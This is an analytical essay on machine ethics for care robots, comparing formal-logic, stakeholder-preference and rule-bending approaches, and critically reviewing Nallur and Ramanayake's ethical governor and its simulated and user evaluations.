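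Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say that such machines are artificial moral agents and that some already exist. They present this as a theorem based on their definitions. An agent is anything that turns perceptions into actions, a moral agent is one that can carry out the four steps, and free will depends on what a system can do in its circumstances. Nallur and Dennis accept that the conclusion follows from these definitions but doubt that the definitions capture what most writers mean by a moral agent. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu answer the objection that a moral agent must be conscious by saying that their machines have "cognitive consciousness", which they define mathematically. They do not think a machine could have conscious experience in the ordinary sense, so the theorem does little to settle the original dispute over whether a machine without experience could be a moral agent.

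Nallur objects mainly to choosing a theory first. In real cases more than one principle may apply, and there is some evidence that people waver between principles when they face a concrete harm, so starting with a theory leaves out much of the problem. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu partly concede this. They allow a designer to choose several theories, but after considerable effort to formalise the main ones, they have found them "pairwise inconsistent", meaning that any two contradict each other. They admit they have no solution ready to recommend, and say they are studying Nallur's work for help.

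The inconsistency is a serious problem for a method based on proof. A machine programmed with two contradictory theories might prove that the same action was both obligatory and forbidden, and in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The four steps therefore look most promising where one organisation can reasonably choose one code, as in the freight yard. A care home is a harder case because patients, relatives and staff may reasonably hold different principles.

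### Correct reasoning from wrong facts

Dennis argues that even a machine with a suitable theory and flawless logic can act badly if an engineer has described the situation wrongly. Her example is a smart home that follows the principle of double effect, under which no intended consequence of an action may be harmful, even if the overall result is good. People need to leave the house at night, so the home should turn on the lights, but the lights use electricity. If the engineer has listed using electricity as a harm and as an intended result of turning on the lights, the home will leave people to find their way out in the dark, even though its proof contains no error. To prevent this, the engineer has to record that the electricity use is unintended or harmless.

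The engineer also needs a definition of intention that a machine can apply, and Dennis doubts that a philosophically satisfactory one exists. She therefore wants builders to check the encoded facts as well as the reasoning. Model checking and testing can both help with this.

Nallur agrees with Dennis about this, and the point also applies to the 2023 proposal, because a stored preference is another fact that someone has to encode. If a care worker asks a patient about calls from the doctor and records the answer as consent to all calls, the robot may follow the recorded preference and still film the patient against their wishes.

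### When stakeholders disagree

Nallur's rule is easy to apply when everyone affected wants the same thing, but many conflicts in elder care arise because people want different things. In Ramanayake and Nallur's scenario 2, a patient is happy to take a call in the room of a bedridden patient who does not want to be seen. The caller and both patients are immediate stakeholders, and Nallur gives no method for combining their preferences.

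If the three voted, the camera would be installed against the wishes of the person whose room it is. A vote would also give someone who mildly dislikes the camera the same weight as someone who is terrified of it. Counting the strength of preferences would require a common scale for different people's wishes, a problem much like that of comparing theories. A veto for anyone on camera would protect the person whose room it is, but it would also let one resident stop a doctor's call in a common room. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a systematic review, lists the question of whose interests should come first as one the field has not settled.

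Dennis has since worked on a planner for such conflicts. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) leave the choice of theories to the owners, regulators or affected people who must approve a system, and expect the approved theories to conflict. Stakeholders can rank the theories or leave some tied. For each possible outcome of an action, the planner checks whether there would be good reason to regret the action. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will have reason to regret missing the chance to save lives. It would have no such reason if it did the research and failed, because it accepted that risk for a good reason. The planner chooses the action least likely to lead to justified regret, so it can choose even when every action violates some theory.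 But ranking the theories also settles whose view counts more, which the planner takes as given.

Bauer also describes a method that Derek Leben developed for self-driving cars from John Rawls's theory of justice. The machine works out who would fare worst under each option, then chooses the option whose worst-off person fares best. In the bedridden patient's room, this would probably keep the camera out, since being filmed while ill is usually worse than missing a call. The method still has to compare harms to different people, but it doesn't let benefits to the majority outweigh the harm to the person who fares worst.

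### When stakeholders prefer something wrong

A stakeholder may also want something harmful. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a care-home resident, Mohammed, who asks a robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. The robot has to weigh his autonomy against everyone's safety. If it disobeys, it should explain why and, where possible, suggest another solution.

In Mohammed's case, other people's interests give the robot a reason to refuse. It is harder when every recorded preference favours the wrong action. Suppose a patient has dementia and cannot express a view, and relatives and staff all want a robot to film the patient in the bathroom because it saves them trouble. A robot that only followed preferences would have no grounds for refusing. Bauer does not make this objection, but it follows from the descriptive approach he identified, since people can hold a value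 without it being right.

Nallur's partial answer is that stakeholders choose between ethical principles and the robot also compares outcomes with those principles, so a preference that no principle supports should not win. But the designer must still choose which principles to include, so the robot depends on the designer's foresight, a dependence Nallur criticized in rule-based systems. Nallur also accepts that a machine able to ignore one way of reasoning could ignore all of them.

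Nallur's survey suggested developing a separate ethics for each domain, such as transport or health care, as a step towards ethical machines. Bauer replies that some machines will work in several domains and so need general principles as well. He favours two-level utilitarianism, in which the machine normally follows everyday rules, some of them specific to its domain. When no rule applies and it has enough time and information, the machine works out which action would bring the most happiness, and it can use the result to build new rules.

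Nallur's rule could fit into a similar structure without the utilitarianism. A general principle could forbid filming people in the bathroom without their consent, whatever anyone else prefers, and stakeholders' preferences could settle the cases that general principles leave open. This seems to be the most defensible form of Nallur's proposal. It also gives Bringsjord and Govindarajulu part of what they want, because someone has to choose the general principles before the robot starts work.

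### Whether machine learning could do the job

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that automating ethics by machine learning alone, without formal logic, is mathematically impossible. They describe machine learning as finding statistical patterns in past data. Ethical principles, however, are declarative, meaning that they are statements a reasoner can apply to facts. The principle that premeditated murder is wrong applies to a killing only if the killer planned it, and whether this killer did so depends on facts that no past data contain. Dennis is less strict and thinks that learned ethical reasoning may be good enough in some situations, although biased training data are a serious problem and nobody knows what a general training set for ethics should contain.

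Large language models weaken the argument by making it hard to maintain that a learned system cannot take new circumstances into account. They learn from data, but they can also reason about whether a written principle applies to a case that nobody has described before. Developers also train them to follow written principles, and Kutasov and colleagues found that training on careful ethical advice improved a model's behaviour in situations unlike the training examples.

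Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could reply that a written principle is declarative, so these models do not learn ethics from statistical patterns alone. That would leave their argument with much less practical force, since the principle can be in ordinary English and the model can use it without a theorem prover. Their stronger point is that a logic-based machine can prove that each action follows from its principles, whereas a language model that applies a principle correctly in 99 cases may still misapply it in the hundredth. But as Dennis's smart home shows, the proof depends on the encoded facts being right.

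Language models also face Nallur's stakeholder problem, on a much larger scale. Developers commonly train them on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, point out that someone has to decide which groups to include, and that values change after training. They conclude that human consensus is not enough and suggest adding insights from moral theory, for example as norms defined in logic.

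### What design cannot settle

Despite their differences, the joint paper's four authors are all extremely wary of giving machines a high level of autonomy in life-and-death decisions, and they mention reports that autonomous weapons have already made such decisions. They also hold that people remain responsible for designing a machine, whether or not it counts as a moral agent. They think most current applications with an ethical impact should use formal reasoning. But it is often hard to tell when a principle applies to a real situation, so builders also need to test their systems, consult stakeholders and keep monitoring after deployment. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu hope that one day only formally verified systems will have the power to take certain ethically important actions.

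Ramanayake and Nallur left other problems out of their scenarios because those problems lie outside the machine. They call these problems "ethics in the large", as opposed to interpersonal ethics. The category includes the isolation of old people, robots that treat adults like children, and robots that deceive them. They believe such problems require families and society to think about what elderly people need.

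Bauer draws a similar line between small-scale interactions and the wider social systems in which machines operate, but he stresses that the two are connected. A telepresence robot could handle every call considerately, and a family might visit less often because the calls go so well. No single decision by the robot would be wrong. Even where design cannot solve this problem, designers could make isolation more or less likely, for instance by having the robot encourage visits.

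*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes a licensed profession, created by law, to make someone answerable for what a machine does. Its members, provisionally called "AI Architects", would have to approve certain AI systems during development and deployment. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020) had already suggested the idea in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*

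An architect would check the training data, follow best practice, and take personal responsibility for the explanations given to people affected by the system. These professional duties would override an employer's instructions, and the law would protect an architect from being fired for carrying them out. A company can ignore its own ethics adviser or abolish the post, but it could not legally release such a system without an architect's approval. If the system harmed someone, the architect might have to justify the decision to other experts. The injured person could sue for negligence, insurance would cover the damages, and a court could bar the architect from the profession.

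The case for this rests mainly on analogy. Of 229 regulated professions in Ireland, NiFhaolain and colleagues found 69 that require such insurance, all in work that affects people's health, safety or rights, which AI can also affect. But a civil engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear, while the architect of a care robot would be approving behaviour that no available test can fully predict. Enforcement could also be difficult. Canada restricts who may use the title of software engineer, but its regulators have had trouble controlling the work itself because it overlaps with ordinary software development.

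NiFhaolain and colleagues expect technology companies to object to the cost. They suggest that governments start by requiring an architect for the AI systems they buy, and then compare projects with and without one to see whether architects reduce human rights violations.

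## How Nallur's group tested its own robot designs

Nallur also designed an ethical governor with Rajitha Ramanayake, whom Nallur's website lists as a doctoral student from 2020. The governor normally enforces rules but lets a care robot break one in certain cases for someone's benefit. Nallur and Ramanayake tried it first in simulation and later with ethicists, care workers and older adults.

### When people bend rules

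Pro-social rule bending means deliberately setting a rule aside in one case for someone else's benefit. The group's earlier papers call it rule breaking. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *Pro-Social Rule Breaking as a Benchmark of Ethical Intelligence in Socio-Technical Systems*, give the example of a lecturer who normally penalises late work but waives the penalty for a bereaved student. They take the idea from the management researcher Elizabeth Morrison, who found in 2006 that 60% of the rule-breaking cases in her study had a pro-social motive. A self-driving car might likewise cross a double white line to avoid a crash, but not because its passenger is late for work. Ramanayake and Nallur consider this ability necessary but not sufficient for ethical behaviour in machines that need human-like judgement.

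Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021) argue in *Immune Moral Models?* that a robot needs a general way to recognise exceptions to its rules, because nobody can foresee every exception and write it into the rules. A written exception might, for example, let a robot enter a private room once the resident has not moved for ten minutes.

To find out when people bend rules, Nallur's group asked 156 people to imagine volunteering at a Covid-19 vaccination centre. The official schedule reserved the doses for an at-risk group. The volunteer could instead give some to local celebrities, who would persuade sceptics to get vaccinated and so help protect 300 people who could not have the vaccine. Members of the at-risk group would then wait two more weeks. Each participant read one version of the scenario, in which the risk of waiting was high, medium or low.

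On average, participants would make up to 50% of the group wait when the risk was low, but only up to 22% when it was high. They were also less willing to break the rule at all when the risk was high. They wanted the celebrities to persuade at least a third of the community, and this minimum did not differ significantly between versions. Ramanayake and colleagues concluded that people bend rules only when the benefit is fairly large and the harm is small. They argued that a machine should never gain a benefit by seriously harming some of the people affected.

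They also think the results distinguish rule bending from utilitarianism, because they expect a utilitarian to give every dose to the celebrities in all three versions. That seems wrong, because a utilitarian also counts the harm to the people who wait, and might give the celebrities fewer doses as that harm grew. The questionnaire was also flawed because it accepted only answers from 1 to 100, so nobody could reply that they would make no one wait.

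### How the governor decides

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes the most developed version of the governor. For each action open to the robot, the governor checks a fixed list of rules and estimates the effect on the resident's autonomy and wellbeing as scores from −1 to 1.

The governor then searches a store of past cases for the three most similar. An elder-care practitioner with over ten years' experience judged whether the action in each stored case was acceptable, and the store also records which value the practitioner had in mind. The three cases vote, with closer ones counting for more. A nearly identical case has a weight of 10 and a case at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 2, so one nearly identical case against an action outvotes two of the more distant cases in favour.

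The last part is the robot's character, a group of settings that the care home chooses. These settings determine how much weight the robot gives to autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk it will take. Ramanayake and Nallur link the design to virtue ethics because the robot acts from a stable character and learns from people with good judgement.

The robot may break a rule only if all four of these conditions hold:

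1. The stored cases favour the action.
2. The action's score for the value behind that verdict is at least (10 − C)/10, where C is the robot's setting for that value.
3. Its score for the other value is at least (C − 10)/10, where C is now the setting for that other value.
4. Its estimated risk is no more than (e^(R/4.17) − 1)/10, where R is the risk setting.

Suppose a rule requires a robot to report a missed painkiller, but the robot could record the missed dose instead. The stored cases favour recording, for the sake of autonomy, and recording has an autonomy score of 0.5. This passes the second condition at an autonomy setting of 8, which requires a score of only 0.2, but fails at a setting of 3, which requires 0.7. The third condition limits the loss of wellbeing. A wellbeing setting of 2 allows a wellbeing score as low as −0.8, while a setting of 9 allows nothing below −0.1. The risk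 limit is about 0.23 at a risk setting of 5 and rises to 1 at a setting of 10.

The governor can also reject an action that obeys every rule. It does so when the stored cases count against the action and either the score for the relevant value is below (C − 10)/10 or the risk is over the limit.

### The medication scenario

In the 2024 simulations, a robot reminds a resident to take their medicine. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but does not take the medicine. The robot's two rules are to obey the resident's instructions and to report to a care worker when someone acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.

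The robot can report the missed dose at once, record it and reset the timer, or remind the resident again. Reporting protects wellbeing but scores −0.7 for autonomy, the same as disobeying an order. Recording scores 0.5 for autonomy, on the assumption that the resident meant to skip the dose. The first extra reminder scores −0.1, the second −0.2, and so on.

Ramanayake and Nallur made six cases by combining three medicines with two histories, in which the resident had previously missed either no doses or two. The medicines were of low importance (such as a painkiller), medium importance (blood pressure medication) or high importance (insulin). In every case, the simulated resident never took the medicine. They tested four robots that differed only in their character settings.

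| Case | Autonomy first, takes risks | Autonomy first, avoids risks | Moderate on all settings | Wellbeing first, takes risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low importance, none missed before | Two more reminders, then record | Keeps reminding | Two more reminders, then record | One more reminder, then report |
| Medium importance, none missed before | Two more reminders, then report | Two more reminders, then report | Two more reminders, then report | Report at once |
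| Low importance, two missed before | One more reminder, then record | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding | Report at once |
| The other three cases | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once |

The first and last robots show the effect of character most clearly. When a resident had already missed two painkillers, the robot that put autonomy first reminded them once more and then recorded the missed dose. The robot that put wellbeing first called a care worker immediately. With insulin, the two behaved identically. The practitioner agreed with the rule, so the first condition for bending it was not met, however extreme the robot's character.

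The cautious autonomy-first robot behaved less sensibly. Its settings ruled out recording as too risky, so it kept reminding the resident about a painkiller until the simulation ended. The governor scored these reminders lower on autonomy than recording. Ramanayake and Nallur admit the behaviour is not ideal but point out that it is predictable from the robot's character.

The score for recording is also questionable. A care worker reviews the robot's records several times a week, so recording information mostly delays its disclosure. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a study of residents, caregivers and therapists, found that residents could feel watched if a robot passed on information about them without their consent, which could erode their autonomy. A resident might reasonably object to both options, yet the governor scores recording as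 a gain for autonomy and the other option as a serious loss.

### Comparison with simpler robots

The year before, in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), Ramanayake and Nallur compared an earlier version of the governor with two alternatives. A simulated resident told a monitoring robot not to follow them into the bathroom. Bathroom visits lasted ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes. The robot could not see through walls. It could stay outside, go in or go to its charging station.

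One robot only followed its rules. A utilitarian robot added up scores for autonomy, wellbeing and the robot's availability. A rule-bending robot had its wellbeing setting at 9 and its autonomy and availability settings at 3. Each step in the table represents 30 seconds.

| Case | Rule-only | Utilitarian | Rule-bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
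| Twenty-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| Ten-minute visit, low battery | Charges at step 26 | Charges at step 1 | Charges at step 26, heads back to check at step 47 |
| Ten-minute visit, past emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

The rule-bending robot did best when the resident never came out. It went in after roughly 15 minutes, nearly two hours before the utilitarian robot, while the rule-only robot never went in. But it did worse than the other two when the resident was merely slow, because it invaded the resident's privacy unnecessarily. The robot couldn't tell these two cases apart until the slow resident came out, so going in early enough for a quick rescue also meant intruding on slow residents. A real robot could avoid some of these intrusions by calling through the door first, which the simulated robot couldn't do.

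Ramanayake and Nallur also count the case with past emergencies as a success. But they describe it as otherwise identical to the ordinary ten-minute visit, which would make this another needless intrusion. The utilitarian robot entered at step 82, long after a ten-minute visit should have ended, so the simulation may not have matched the description.

The two rival robots were easy to outperform. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately gave the rule-only robot incomplete rules, like those of real systems, but one more rule about long visits would have corrected its behavior in this case.

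The utilitarian robot's delay comes largely from the scores its designers chose. Going in scored −0.7 for autonomy and 0.7 for wellbeing, a total of zero. Staying out scored 1 for autonomy, plus a wellbeing score that fell slowly towards −1. Availability aside, staying out had the higher total until wellbeing had almost reached its minimum. Scores that gave more weight to a possible collapse would have sent the robot in much sooner. *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, a set of talk slides by Nallur, describes a comparison over two dilemmas in which the utilitarian robot did favour wellbeing. The slides say it still behaved unpredictably, but give no figures.

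### What ethicists, care workers and older adults thought

Two ethicists rated the four medication robots in all six cases, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Of the 48 scores that Ramanayake and Nallur report, 37 were 4 or 5, ten were 3 and one was 2. The average was 4.1. Nallur's slides list most scores as 3, probably because a symbol for "at least" is missing.

The ethicists' scores averaged 4.5 in the three cases where every robot reported at once and 3.7 in the three where character made a difference. They therefore liked the robots best when the robots did what the fixed rule required. There are no ratings of a rule-only robot for comparison, so the scores cannot show that bending the rule is an improvement.

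The ethicists also had to consider each robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion, so they were partly rating consistency. One ethicist gave both autonomy-first robots only a 3 for immediately reporting a resident who had missed three doses of blood pressure medication. This ethicist expected robots with such a strong character to override the practitioner. The only 2 went to the moderate robot, for repeatedly reminding a resident about a painkiller.

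The group also ran a Wizard-of-Oz study with care workers and older adults, in which a person secretly controlled a robot that seemed to act by itself. According to Nallur's slides, trust rose significantly more on average for robots that bent rules. Participants were also highly satisfied with the robots' explanations, although these had less effect on trust. The slides do not give the number of participants or the size of the effect. Neither Ramanayake's list of publications nor Nallur's website includes a fuller report.

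This study comes closest to the testing with affected people that Nallur found lacking elsewhere. But a person controlled the robot, so the study can show how people react to rule bending but not whether the software bends rules at the right moments.

### New situations

A robot that relies on stored cases also needs to handle situations that are not among them. The medication simulations probably did not test this, because the store already held the practitioner's opinion on each scenario. Nallur's slides describe separate tests of whether the governor could use known cases to recognise new situations that called for bending a rule. The group measured differences in the outcome, order and timing of the robot's actions.

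The governor did well when the store described scenarios in moderate or high detail. It improved as the store grew and, except at very low levels of detail, as the cases became more varied. But it could generalise only to a limited extent from one dilemma to another, so experience with missed medicines might help a robot with a different medicine but not with a closed bathroom door. Results also differed between robots. The slides again give no figures, so readers can't tell how often the governor failed.

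### The design by Nallur's own standards

The governor does well on simulation, testing with users and public code, which are among the criteria Nallur used to compare other people's systems. It does not learn continuously, so someone has to add or revise its cases. Ramanayake and Nallur advise doing this regularly because ethical standards change. The published simulations involve only one robot and one resident, so they do not test the conflicts between residents that make several of the group's own elder-care scenarios difficult. The slides mention a telepresence robot with seven character profiles, but do not report how it handled particular conflicts.

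Robustness is harder to judge. One mistyped number is less likely to cause an error in the governor than in the Asimov robot, because the governor bends a rule only when the stored cases and the scores both support doing so. Ramanayake and Nallur say its parts can make up for one another's shortcomings, but that the simulated version is too simple for real use. They also say a care home could not get every combination of behaviours by adjusting the character settings. For example, a wellbeing setting high enough to make the robot report a missed painkiller at once would also make it report missed blood pressure medication.

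The group wrote the governor as well as the scenarios, rules, scoring formulas and rival robots. Other teams can change all of these in the group's published code, and a test on another team's scenarios would be much stronger evidence. The practitioner and the two ethicists provided some outside judgement, but on problems the group had chosen.

### Safety guarantees

A rule-only governor can guarantee that a robot obeys its rules, but obedience makes the robot safe only if the rules suit the situation. The best argument for letting robots bend rules comes from the bathroom simulation, where the rule-only robot obeyed perfectly and would have left an unconscious resident on the floor.

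The published governor gives up more than it needs to, though, because it treats every rule as breakable. It also does not fully enforce the group's principle that rule bending must never cause serious harm. With a wellbeing setting of 1, the third condition would accept a wellbeing score of −0.9, close to the worst possible, if the stored cases and the risk limit allowed the action. In the medication simulations, the practitioner's judgements prevented this, but one badly judged case could remove that protection in similar situations.

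Some guarantees are still possible. The four conditions are exact, so formal verification could in principle show that the robot never bends a rule against the verdict of its stored cases, though not that the verdict was right. A care home could also make a few rules unbreakable, such as always reporting a missed dose of insulin. That rule would have changed nothing in the simulations, since all four robots reported missed insulin immediately anyway.

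Ramanayake and colleagues also suggest that if the governor keeps trying to override the same rule, its designers can infer that the rule needs changing. A care home could get this benefit without letting the robot break any rules if the robot suggested exceptions to a care worker instead. That would work for a missed painkiller, when there is time to wait for an answer. But the home will still have to decide beforehand whether the robot may enter a bathroom when a resident has collapsed there and nobody answers the robot's call.
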